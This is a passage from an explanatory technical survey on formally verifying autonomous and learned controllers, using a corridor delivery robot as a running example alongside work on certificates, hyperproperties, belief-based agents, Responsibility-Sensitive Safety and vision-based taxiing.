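One example is a random walk. A number x starts between 2 and 3, and each step adds a random amount between −2 and 1, with all values equally likely. On average x falls by 0.5 per step. If it ever exceeds 100, it gets stuck there. The requirement is G F (x ≤ 0), meaning that x is zero or negative infinitely often.

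For the safety part, they use the function −9 + (5/16)x. It starts at −8 or below and falls by 5/32 per step on average, and its change in any one step lies within a range of width 1. A known theorem limits the probability that such a function ever reaches zero. If it starts at least h below zero, falls by ε on average and has a range of width M, the limit is

exp(−8hε/M²) = exp(−8 × 8 × 5/32) = e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005.

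The function is zero at x = 28.8, so with probability above 99.99%, x stays below 28.8, far from 100. For liveness, the proof uses the function 183.5 + 0.75x while the automaton waits for x to reach zero or less. This function falls by 0.375 per step on average, so the wait ends with probability one.

The certificate's bound is correct but very loose, because it uses only the average fall and the range of each step. A standard estimate for random walks puts the chance of ever reaching 100 below 10⁻⁶⁰.

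As with barrier certificates, software can search for these functions, using a solver to choose the coefficients of polynomials. Henzinger and colleagues tried 11 problems based on random walks. In five of them, the random steps pushed x upwards and the software also had to find a controller to push it back down. It solved all 11 at a probability of 99.99%, taking between 0.35 and 172 seconds on a laptop.

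The method requires polynomial equations for the system and its controller, although different equations may apply in different regions. A network of ReLU neurons meets this requirement in principle, because it is linear within each region. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the solver would need a separate formula for each region.

Larger systems also need more coefficients. A linear function of x has two. A drone model with 12 variables for position, orientation and speed needs 91 coefficients for a polynomial of degree two and 1,820 for one of degree four. A certificate contains several polynomials for each state of the automaton. A failed search doesn't mean that the requirement is false. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) reports that relaxing the condition that the certificate is never negative makes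 searches for certificates of probability-one requirements succeed substantially more often.

### Certificates from reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning algorithm often estimates each state's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. Abate and colleagues proved that, with a suitable reward, this **value function** can be turned into a certificate.

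Suppose the corridor robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery, and a reward k steps away counts 0.99ᵏ times as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the expected total of these discounted rewards from that state on, which can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value is higher the closer the robot is to its next delivery, so 100 minus the value falls on average until the delivery happens. That makes 100 minus the value a certificate for G F delivered, but only if the policy meets the requirement with probability one and the expected time to the next delivery has an upper limit. If the policy doesn't meet the requirement, the certificate conditions must fail in some state, and a check can find the failure.

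Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, where an agent moves in the intended direction two thirds of the time and slips sideways otherwise. Their eight requirements covered every class in the Manna–Pnueli hierarchy. For each requirement, they compared a policy that meets it with probability one and a policy that doesn't. The certificates passed the check for all eight good policies and failed it for all eight bad ones, including one that met its requirement 83% of the time.

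These tests involved no learning. Abate and colleagues knew all the probabilities and calculated the value functions exactly, and left networks that approximate a value function for future work. Such approximations would have to be accurate. With p = 0.25, the corridor robot's value is about 4.7 at a delivery and 3.7 one step later, and then it climbs by only about 0.04 per step on average, so errors of that size could make the check fail. In May 2026, Abate and colleagues wrote that no method yet existed for learning supermartingale certificates for ω-regular requirements from data.

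### Deadlines for neural controllers

For systems with a neural network controller, researchers have made more progress on requirements with a time limit. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn any time-bounded STL requirement into a question about the output of a single network.

The score of an STL requirement consists of minima and maxima, and ReLU neurons can calculate both. For example,

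min(x, y) = ½(x + y) − ½ max(0, x − y) − ½ max(0, y − x).

For x = 5 and y = 3, this gives 4 − 1 − 0 = 3. Hashemi and colleagues combine such units into a network that takes in a whole run and outputs its score. The network needs no training because the formula determines all its parameters.

They also replace the environment's equations with a ReLU network trained on a million or more simulated steps. Then they chain together copies of the controller and environment networks, one pair for each time step, and attach the scoring network at the end. The result is one long network that computes the score from the starting state. If a reachability tool proves that the score is positive for every permitted starting state, the controller meets the requirement in this model.

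In one test, the controller had to reach a target region between steps 75 and 100 and stay out of two other regions. The part of the network that simulates the run had 900 layers. An exact analysis took 19 minutes and showed that the score was always positive, between 0.0150 and 0.0161, which proves that the controller meets the requirement. A faster, approximate analysis took 35 seconds but could only place the score between −0.0319 and 0.0256, which neither proves nor disproves that the controller meets it.

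More complicated requirements took longer to prove. Proving that a system visits two regions in order, each within its own time window, took 78 seconds. Three regions took 33 minutes, and four took 39 minutes. When Hashemi and colleagues moved the last time window one step later, the requirement became false, and the tool took 17 minutes to show this.

Another requirement, for cruise control, is that whenever the gap to the car in front becomes too small at any of the first 50 steps, it must recover within three steps. This resembles "the gap keeps recovering", but after step 53 the car may do anything. The proof also depends on a trained network that models the environment. If that network predicts the other car's motion badly, the real car may break the requirement despite the proof.

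Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, calculates a probability instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The example is also a cruise control system, and the formula describes a failure in which the gap becomes unsafe and stays unsafe for the next five steps. The paper reports that the probability of such a failure beginning is about 3 in a billion within 10 steps, 1.9% within 20 steps and 1.2% within 30 steps. The last two figures can't both be right for the same starting conditions, because every failure that begins within 20 steps also begins within 30.

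### From the examples to real controllers

The systems in these studies are small. The table compares three of them with the ACAS Xu prototype for unmanned aircraft.

| Work | State of the system | Largest controller |
|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues | One number | Linear formulas |
| Abate and colleagues | One of 400 grid cells | A fixed choice of direction for each situation |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Up to six numbers | 107 hidden neurons, or about 2,000 parameters in a differently shaped network |
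| ACAS Xu prototype | Position, speed and heading of two aircraft | 45 networks with 300 neurons each |

Even ACAS Xu is a small example, because its networks take only a few numbers as input. A robot that steers by camera usually has a network with millions of parameters, and a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels adds 10,000 numbers to its input. A polynomial of degree two in 10,000 variables has about 50 million coefficients. The hardware tasks in *Neural Model Checking* are closer to industrial practice, but they involve circuits with exact descriptions and no neural controller.

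Dividing the problem by level can narrow the gap. The 40-state corridor model already does this by treating "move one cell" as a single step and ignoring motors and cameras. The countdown then proves that deliveries continue, provided that every one-cell move finishes. For the network that drives the motors, engineers could prove that each move meets a deadline, such as 20 control steps. Twenty steps is well within the time windows that Hashemi and colleagues analysed.

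The proof for one move has to cover every condition in which a move can begin, and show that the robot ends the move in a condition from which the next one can begin. If it does, a proof about 20 control steps supports a guarantee that the robot will keep making deliveries indefinitely. If the robot steers by camera, the proof also needs a model of what the camera sees. The guarantee still depends on people opening the door.

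## Requirements that compare runs or concern the agent's choices

Suppose the corridor robot's owners also want it to treat every recipient alike. One day it takes 40 steps to bring the caretaker a parcel. That run alone doesn't show whether the robot discriminates, because people may have kept the door shut for part of the time. We would also need to know how long the robot would have taken to bring the director a parcel with the door open and shut at the same steps.

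Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named requirements like this and developed a theory of them. An ordinary property is a set of runs, whereas a **hyperproperty** is a set of sets of runs. If T is the set of all runs a system can produce, the system has the property P if every run in T is in P (T ⊆ P), and it has the hyperproperty H if T itself is one of the sets in H (T ∈ H).

Every ordinary property can be rewritten as a hyperproperty. The additions are requirements on how runs relate to each other, such as these three for the robot:

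- If two distance readings differ by at most 1 cm, the robot's speed commands differ by at most 5 cm/s.
- If two runs have the same door history and differ only in who the recipient is, the parcel arrives at the same step in both.
- For every run in which the robot carries medicine, there is another in which it makes the same movements but carries something else.

No single run can violate any of them, because the same run could also occur in a system that meets the requirement.

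The first requirement is a global version of the local robustness checks described earlier, which fix one input and vary it slightly. It can be too strict for a robot that can only drive or wait. The robot must switch between the two at some distance reading, so two arbitrarily close readings on either side of that point lead to different actions. Engineers then have to exempt some readings or let the speed vary smoothly.

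Two finite recordings are enough to show a violation of the recipient requirement. If the door histories are the same, but the director's parcel arrives at step 18 and the caretaker's hasn't arrived by then, the requirement is violated whatever happens later. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement **k-safety** if any violation can be shown with at most k finite recordings. The first two requirements on the list are 2-safety, and ordinary safety is 1-safety.

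### Verifying two copies side by side

**Self-composition** turns a comparison of runs into a requirement on a single run. The engineer combines two copies of the original system into a larger one, whose states are pairs of the original's states. "The two parcels arrive at the same step" is then an ordinary safety property of the larger system. Clarkson and Schneider proved that k copies suffice for every k-safety requirement.

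In the corridor, one copy of the robot carries parcels for the director and the other for the caretaker, and both face the same door. This gives 800 states, as many as for two robots in one corridor. One invariant that works is that both copies are in the same cell and either both have a parcel or neither does. Every step preserves it, because the robot's rule doesn't depend on the recipient. Since 40 of the 800 states satisfy the invariant, a tool has to check only 80 steps. If somebody adds a rule that the robot pauses in cell 9 with the caretaker's parcels, the invariant fails at that step, and the tool can return the two runs as a counterexample.

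The copies of a learned policy may not stay in step as closely. A system with n states has n² pairs of states, and five independent copies of the 40-state corridor already have more than 100 million combinations. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLU neurons between them, with up to 2⁶⁰⁰ on/off patterns. A practical advantage of self-composition is that engineers can keep their existing tools. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* uses it to verify hyperproperties with tools that engineers already apply to industrial designs.

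If the robot sometimes pauses at random, two runs with the same door history can differ even though the robot ignores the recipient. The engineer can give both copies the same random numbers, or the owners can require only that average waiting times be equal.

### Naming one network twice

The toy network from earlier shows why a verifier should analyse the copies together. It computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for a sensor error x between −1 and 1. Suppose two errors x and x′ differ by at most 0.1, and the verifier must prove that their scores also differ by at most 0.1. Bounding each score separately places both between 0 and 1, which only proves that they differ by at most 1.

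Splitting both copies into cases by sign answers the question. If x and x′ have the same sign, the scores differ by exactly as much as the errors do. If they have opposite signs, both lie within 0.1 of zero, so both scores are between 0 and 0.1. The proof depends on keeping the constraint that links the two inputs.

Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard file format for such problems, could not express this link. The format, which the VNN-COMP competition uses for its requirements, supported only one network with one input and one output. Researchers got around this by merging several copies of the network into one large network. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the merged network is not the one that engineers deploy, and that solvers can't reuse results about one copy for the other. In the new version, a specification can declare a second network "equal-to"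 the first and set conditions on the inputs and outputs of both. Roy and colleagues mention global robustness as one use. Another is monotonicity, for example that a shorter distance to the door never leads to a higher speed.

The format spread quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and that the tools could handle most of them. The format makes these specifications readable, but the solver still has to search over two inputs instead of one.

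### When two copies are not enough

A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, and a verifier checks whether any inputs fit the description. This suits 2-safety, where a counterexample is a pair of inputs, but not the requirement that the robot's movements hide what it carries. A run with medicine violates that requirement if no matching run exists, and showing this requires ruling out every possible match.

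This requirement can also fail after a change that looks harmless. Suppose the robot may travel fast or slowly with any parcel, so its speed reveals nothing. An engineer then makes it always carry medicine slowly and everything else fast. Every run of the new robot was possible for the old one, so the new robot meets every ordinary requirement that the old one met. Yet anybody in the corridor can now tell which parcels contain medicine. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point with a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, and a later version that always outputs the secret. The recipient requirement can't fail this way, because removing runs can't create a new pair of runs that violates it.

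Hiding a secret from an observer in this way is called opacity. *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how to verify a version of it for systems with continuous motion and random disturbances. The observer knows the system's equations and sees its outputs with limited precision. The requirement is that, with at least a chosen probability, the observer can't be sure that the system started in a secret state, such as "medicine on board".

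Cui and colleagues pair the actual run with a hypothetical one and add an automaton that tracks whether the two still look alike. Barrier certificates for this combined system bound the probability of success over a fixed number of steps. The method starts from equations for the whole system, without a separate controller. Engineers could write a frozen policy into those equations, but a large neural network would make the certificate much harder to find.

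No number of copies is enough to check a requirement about an average. However slow a finite set of recorded deliveries is, the system could have enough fast ones to bring its overall average below five minutes. Engineers therefore need probabilities, as in the earlier countdown to the average delivery time.

### What the agent believes when it acts

The requirements so far concern what happens in the corridor. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) verify a narrower requirement, that an agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe. They argue that a model of the real world always rests on assumptions, which can be buried so deep that the model's users never see them. Analyzing the agent's choices doesn't require such a model.

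If B p means that the agent believes p, the safety property G ¬bad becomes G B ¬bad, and the liveness property F good becomes F B good. To check such formulas, a tool must be able to look up what the agent believes, so Dennis and colleagues work with **belief-desire-intention** agents, whose programs explicitly store the agent's current beliefs, its long-term goals, and the goals it is actively pursuing.

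Such a program consists mainly of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and a list of actions. For example, the corridor robot might have a plan that is triggered by the goal of delivering a parcel, applies if the robot believes it is in cell 5 and the door is open, and moves the robot forward one cell. Dennis and colleagues write these programs in a language called Gwendolen and check them with AJPF, a model checker that runs the agent's actual program instead of a simplified model. Whenever the program requests sensor information, AJPF tries every possible response.

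One of their case studies is a robot that searches a grid of three by three squares for a person trapped under rubble. At each square, its sensors may or may not report a person. AJPF proved, among other things, that:

- if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty;
- if it never believes that it sees a person, it eventually believes that it has been to every square.

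Neither result depends on how the wheels or sensors work. To prove that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions: the robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square, it is always right about its own position, and the person doesn't move. They then used a separate logic tool to derive the conclusion. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the person could move into a square that the robot has already searched.

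The method slows down as systems grow. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) applied it to vehicles that join and leave a convoy. One requirement was that a vehicle start changing lanes only after the convoy's leader has agreed. The model checker, AJPF, was at least ten times slower than the Java checker it is built on. It was too slow to check the whole convoy and couldn't handle time limits, so they checked beliefs one vehicle at a time and used another model checker, Uppaal, for timing.

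A more recent design uses a belief-based agent only as a supervisor. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) describe a wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. Conventional navigation software drives the robot, and a small Gwendolen agent must stop it when a laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 cm. Benjumea and colleagues verified the agent with AJPF and tested the complete robot in simulation and the laboratory.

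Verifying that the agent decides to stop doesn't guarantee that the robot stops in time. With the brakes from the earlier example, which slow the robot by 1 m/s every second, it can stop within 5 cm only if it is moving slower than about 0.32 m/s. To use this result to prove anything about collisions, an engineer would also need the braking rule or a speed limit.

### The robot with a broken sensor

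Suppose the corridor robot is a belief-based agent, the door has its latch, and the door sensor gets stuck on "open". The robot arrives in cell 5 with a parcel while the door is shut. It believes that the door is open, drives forward and hits it. Two requirements then have different outcomes:

- "The robot never drives at the door while it believes the door is closed" holds.
- "The robot never hits the closed door" fails.

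To connect the two requirements, we also need to assume that whenever the door is closed, the robot's sensor leads it to believe the door is closed. With this assumption and the latch, the requirement on the robot's choices implies the requirement on the world. If the robot hit the door, it must have driven at the door while the door was closed. It would then have believed the door was closed, and the requirement on its choices forbids driving at the door with that belief.

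Guaranteeing delivery requires the opposite assumption, that the robot believes the door is closed only when it is. A sensor stuck on "closed" never causes a collision, but it leaves the robot waiting in cell 5 forever, even if people keep opening the door.

A robot with no door sensor can drive into a closed door without breaking the requirement on choices, because it never believes that the door is closed. A stricter requirement would let the robot drive at the door only if it believes the door is open. Dennis and colleagues' formula G B ¬bad is strict in this way, but they paraphrase it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which an agent with no beliefs would also satisfy. The robot with the stuck sensor meets even the stricter requirement.

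A proof about the robot's choices is still useful after a collision, because it rules out the decision rule as the cause, so investigators can focus on the sensor, the brakes or the latch. But the owners can't use it to predict how often collisions will happen, since that depends largely on how often the robot's perception gives it false beliefs.

### Policies without readable beliefs

One objection is that most learned policies have no beliefs that anyone can look up. A network that turns camera images into motor commands may contain no variable for "the door is closed", in which case B has nothing to refer to.

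One response is to keep the decisions out of the network. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose that a belief-based agent make a robot's high-level decisions, such as where to go next, while neural networks do narrower jobs such as recognising objects in images. A network would then supply a belief such as "door closed", and a model checker could verify how the agent acts on it. This works where people can write the plans in advance, but the main reason for learning a policy is that nobody knows how to write one.

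Engineers could also look for beliefs inside the network. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a specification to refer to the values of hidden neurons, so if engineers found a value that reliably indicated a closed door, they could write a requirement about it. They would still have to show that the value means what they think, and that the network doesn't act on some other information instead.

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that trust requires readable knowledge. Sifakis distinguishes behavioural properties, which depend only on a system's inputs and outputs, from cognitive properties, which concern how an agent uses its knowledge to decide. If a car runs a red light, its behaviour doesn't show whether it didn't know the rule or knew it and prioritised something else. Passing a driving test doesn't show that an AI system understands traffic and other drivers' intentions either,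 although examiners assume this of humans who pass.

Sifakis therefore proposes an agent with an explicit memory for its goals, the rules that apply to it and its knowledge of the world. This would let people inspect its decisions, although Sifakis acknowledges that the knowledge could be wrong and that the agent might still break the rules. Machine-learned systems often lack such structured knowledge, and Sifakis regards rigorously defining cognitive properties, let alone verifying them, as an open problem.

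Some of these properties may be easier to check than this suggests. Sifakis expects a rational agent to act similarly in logically equivalent situations and, if it succeeds at a hard task, to succeed at a comparable easier one. For example, extra cars in other lanes shouldn't change how a car follows the vehicle ahead if they don't affect what it should do. Both conditions compare runs, so engineers can express them as hyperproperties and look for violations without inspecting the agent's beliefs, but they have to specify which situations count as equivalent and which as easier. According to Sifakis, experiments in simulation show that AI driving systems don't reliably meet these conditions, so success in a difficult test is weak evidence of success in easier cases.

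The case for verifying cognitive properties is strongest where the evidence comes from tests, because an agent's reasons can help predict what it will do in untested situations. A proof about behaviour already covers the situations in its environment model. Outside that model, knowing what the agent believes and how it decides may be the best available guide to what it will do.

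## Verifying a system whose surroundings respond to it

A verification theorem covers only environments that satisfy its assumptions, φ. Stronger assumptions make the theorem easier to prove but less likely to apply. For the corridor robot, most of φ concerns the people at the door, who may change their habits once a robot starts using the door.

### Three models of the people at the door

In an unrestricted model, people can do anything physically possible at each step. In a probabilistic model, each of their actions has a fixed probability. In an adversarial model, they choose every action as if trying to make the robot fail. The table shows the results for the robot's two requirements under each model, with and without the latch that holds the door still.

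| Model of people | Never hit the closed door (no latch) | Never hit the closed door (latch) | Keep delivering (latch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | False | True | False |
| Fixed probabilities | False in the long run, with probability one | True | True, with probability one |
| Opponent | False, unless the robot never uses the doorway | True | False |

Fixed probabilities help verify that the robot makes its deliveries, but not that it never crashes. Suppose, as before, that one trip in 50,000 ends in a crash. The chance of at least one crash is about 2% over 1,000 trips and 63% over 50,000, and it approaches 100% as the trips continue. The owners would have to limit the crash rate, or the chance of a crash within a fixed period, instead of requiring that the robot never crash.

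For a finished controller, the unrestricted and adversarial models give the same answers, because the opponent can pick any run that the unrestricted model allows. The opponent matters when engineers are still choosing the controller and want one that succeeds whatever people do. Without a latch, an opponent can shut the door after any sensor reading, so a controller can guarantee that it won't hit the door only by never driving through the doorway.

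Unrestricted models of the environment have worked well for conventional software and hardware. Seshia and colleagues explain that a device driver has a well-defined interface with its surroundings, so a model can safely include some behaviour that never occurs. In rush-hour traffic, however, engineers may not be able to list the relevant variables, and an unrestricted model is likely to produce so many spurious counterexamples that verification becomes useless.

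### The freezing robot

A robot that plans its own path can run into the same difficulty while it is operating. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Suppose a robot is travelling at 1 m/s along a corridor two metres wide, and a person is standing in the middle of the corridor, four metres ahead. Walking at 1 m/s, the person can reach either wall within a second, so they could be anywhere across the corridor by the time the robot arrives. A planner that allows for every possible movement therefore finds no safe way past. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that in a crowd, such predictions together block all the robot's paths.

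The planner needs a model of how people respond to the robot, because better predictions of each person don't solve the problem. If four people walk side by side towards the robot in a corridor, even a perfect forecast of where they would go without the robot leaves no gap for it to pass through. A gap opens only because the people step aside for the robot.

The 2015 study tested this in 488 runs. In crowds of nearly 0.8 people per square metre, its best planner with a model of cooperation performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this one.

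Robots can also become too cautious at crowd densities well below those at which they freeze. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one experiment in which performance was three times worse at 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55.

A proof of passive safety would not reveal this problem, since a stationary robot always meets that requirement. But relying on people to step aside adds an assumption to φ, which can fail when someone is looking at a phone.

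### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from driving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, point out that a car could avoid this situation only by staying in the parking lot. They propose changing the requirement from "no collision" to "no collision that the car causes".

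**Responsibility-Sensitive Safety** (RSS) expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematical form. Under its five basic rules, a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where visibility is poor and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each formal RSS rule as a pair. One part is a condition that the car can check immediately, and the other is a "proper response" that keeps it safe if the condition holds when the response begins. For a car that follows another in a single lane, the condition is that the gap is greater than both zero and

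vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B).

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and B is the assumed maximum braking rate of the front car. The first three terms are the corridor robot's braking rule in another form. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

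Hasuo gives example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the required gap is 6 + 0.09 + 53.05 − 25, or about 34.1 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car never hits the one in front if it starts with a safe gap and responds properly whenever the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the absence of collisions when one car follows another. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that engineers can treat each of the other vehicles as a black box that keeps to the rules, without modelling how it makes decisions.

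The proof therefore assumes that other drivers behave responsibly, and the car has to do the same so that they can rely on it. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m instead of 25, and a car following 34.2 m behind may hit it, although under RSS the following car is not to blame.

A larger value of B makes the assumption safer but requires a longer gap. With no limit on B, a car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which in this example requires a 59 m gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such driving would prevent normal traffic flow, and that regulators should set reasonable values.

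Similarly, the corridor robot can hit the door without breaking its weaker requirement, never to drive at the door while the sensor reads "closed".

### Objections to RSS

The distance formula depends on numbers that a car may not know. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that ice, slopes, bends and overheated brakes can all reduce a car's braking, while new tyres might let the car in front stop faster than expected. If cars always left a gap suitable for an icy hill, few people would want to use them. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into small regions and proving safety separately in each, which leaves uncertainty about which region the car is in.

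They also found collisions that the formula misses. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of one second. The front car stops after 50 m and the rear car after 45 m, so the formula requires no gap. But two seconds after the front car starts braking, it has travelled 32 m and the rear car 36 m, so they collide unless the initial gap was more than 4 m.

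The original theorem is still correct, because its proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover the case where the front car cannot.

Blame can be hard to define. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a driver departs from the proper response in a way that helps other road users. RSS also doesn't guarantee that traffic keeps moving, as *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) notes when applying it to air corridors.

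Nevertheless, *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS as widely adopted. Regulators have chosen a different standard. UN News (2026) reported in June that a new UN regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. The January draft also required freedom from "unreasonable safety risk", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). A car could be blameless in every collision and still fall short of the human standard if a competent driver would have compensated for more of other people's mistakes. The fifth RSS rule reduces the difference between RSS and the human standard but may not remove it.

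### People who learn what the robot does

Suppose engineers watch the corridor door for a month before the robot arrives and find it open at one step in four. From this they calculate that the robot will average 24 steps between deliveries. Once the robot is working, people notice that it waits at the closed door, so they stop opening the door for it. If the door is then open at one step in ten, the average rises to 18 + 2 × 9 = 36 steps, although the robot's program is the same.

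Delivery can also stop being certain. Suppose people lose interest during each wait, so that the chance of the door being open is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The chance is never zero, but the probability that the door stays shut forever is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

The earlier proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed probability that the door is open. To repair the proof, engineers would need a lower limit on that probability that holds however long the robot waits.

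A Markov decision process can represent people's changing habits if its state includes what they have seen the robot do. But engineers then have to know how people react to the robot, which they can't learn from a month of observations made without it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise the same problem for simulators. Validating a simulator with one driving policy doesn't validate it for another. Suppose a simulator reproduces one policy's accident rate to within one in a billion. Engineers then use it to test a new policy that, once in 100 million cases, makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. The old policy never made this manoeuvre, so the simulator may not include the drivers' reaction, and the tests can miss the resulting accidents.

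### Replacing a camera with its error rates

An environment model must also describe what the system's sensors will output. This is difficult for a camera because nobody can write equations for every image it might produce. TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system, takes a picture of an airport taxiway and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller uses these estimates to steer.

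In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers and counted how often it confused one range of positions or headings with another. The table shows the results for heading.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
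|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws an estimate at random according to these rates, the controller acts on it, and the aircraft moves. When the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network gets the position right 84.2% of the time and the heading right 67.5% of the time. The model treats the two errors as independent, so in the model both estimates are right 57% of the time.

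A wrong estimate doesn't necessarily cause a failure, because the controller may correct the aircraft's course at the next step. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, calculates the probability that errors accumulate until the aircraft is more than 8 m from the line or more than 35 degrees off course. One calculation for 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds, because the size of the model doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the network.

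The calculation assumes that the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that this matters greatly, because the network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps each, given at least a 90% probability that it started on the line and pointing straight ahead.

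| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for darkness. The pooled model also draws the lighting afresh at every step, even though real darkness persists from one step to the next. After the images are separated by lighting, the model still draws each error independently, although a shadow that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next.

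Watson and colleagues also give a rule for when nobody knows the order of the lighting conditions in advance. Suppose the probability of failure in each stretch is at most ε whatever the lighting, and an aircraft that hasn't failed ends the stretch in conditions where the same limit applies again. The probability of failure over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1%, this is 9.6% for ten stretches and 63% for 100, so the bound becomes useless if the number of stretches is unlimited. It also covers only the conditions that somebody listed, so fog would need its own images and error rates.

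### Acting on partial information

An agent that can't see the whole state can track how likely each state is, given what it has observed. The usual model for this is a **partially observable Markov decision process**, or POMDP. If the corridor robot's door sensor is unreliable, for example, the robot might be 90% sure that the door is open. The corridor has only 40 states, but there are infinitely many ways to distribute probability among them.

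In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that it is undecidable whether an agent in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has a policy that, given unlimited time to act, reaches the goal with a probability above a chosen threshold. No algorithm can answer this for every POMDP, even if each has finitely many states. If the agent sees the whole state, standard algorithms can answer the question efficiently.

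This result limits the search for a policy more than the verification of an existing one. A policy with finite memory and a finite environment together form a finite system, so a tool can calculate the probability of success. The TaxiNet analysis was possible because the controller was fixed and used only the latest estimate. A deadline also makes the question decidable, because it leaves finitely many plans to compare, although their number grows extremely quickly.

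When a requirement must hold in every run, engineers can ignore the probabilities and track the set of possible states. This also makes the problem finite, but 40 states have about a trillion subsets, and some problems require a tool to consider a large share of them.

### Assumptions that a robot can check

Seshia and colleagues propose that a system check its assumptions about its environment while it runs. During design, engineers would look for assumptions that are strong enough to prove the requirement and that the system can monitor efficiently. Ideally these would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, but engineers may accept stronger ones that are easier to monitor or to explain to a human operator. By 2017, Seshia and colleagues had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

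For example, the corridor robot's proof assumes that the latch holds the door. A contact sensor on the latch could confirm this before each move through the doorway, and the robot could wait if the latch was loose. Such a warning has to come early enough for the system to act on it. In the RSS example, the rear car detects that the front car can brake at 10 m/s² only when the front car brakes that hard, and by then the gap may already be too small.

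No monitor can detect a violation of the fairness assumption that people keep opening the door, because it is a liveness property. Engineers could instead monitor the stronger assumption that the door never stays shut for more than ten minutes, and have the robot call for help if it does.

A system can monitor its own perception. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check to TaxiNet that detects patterns inside the network associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after repeated failures. About 82% of the test images passed, and the network's accuracy on heading was 76% for these, compared with 70% for all test images. The check also reduced the calculated risk of failure.

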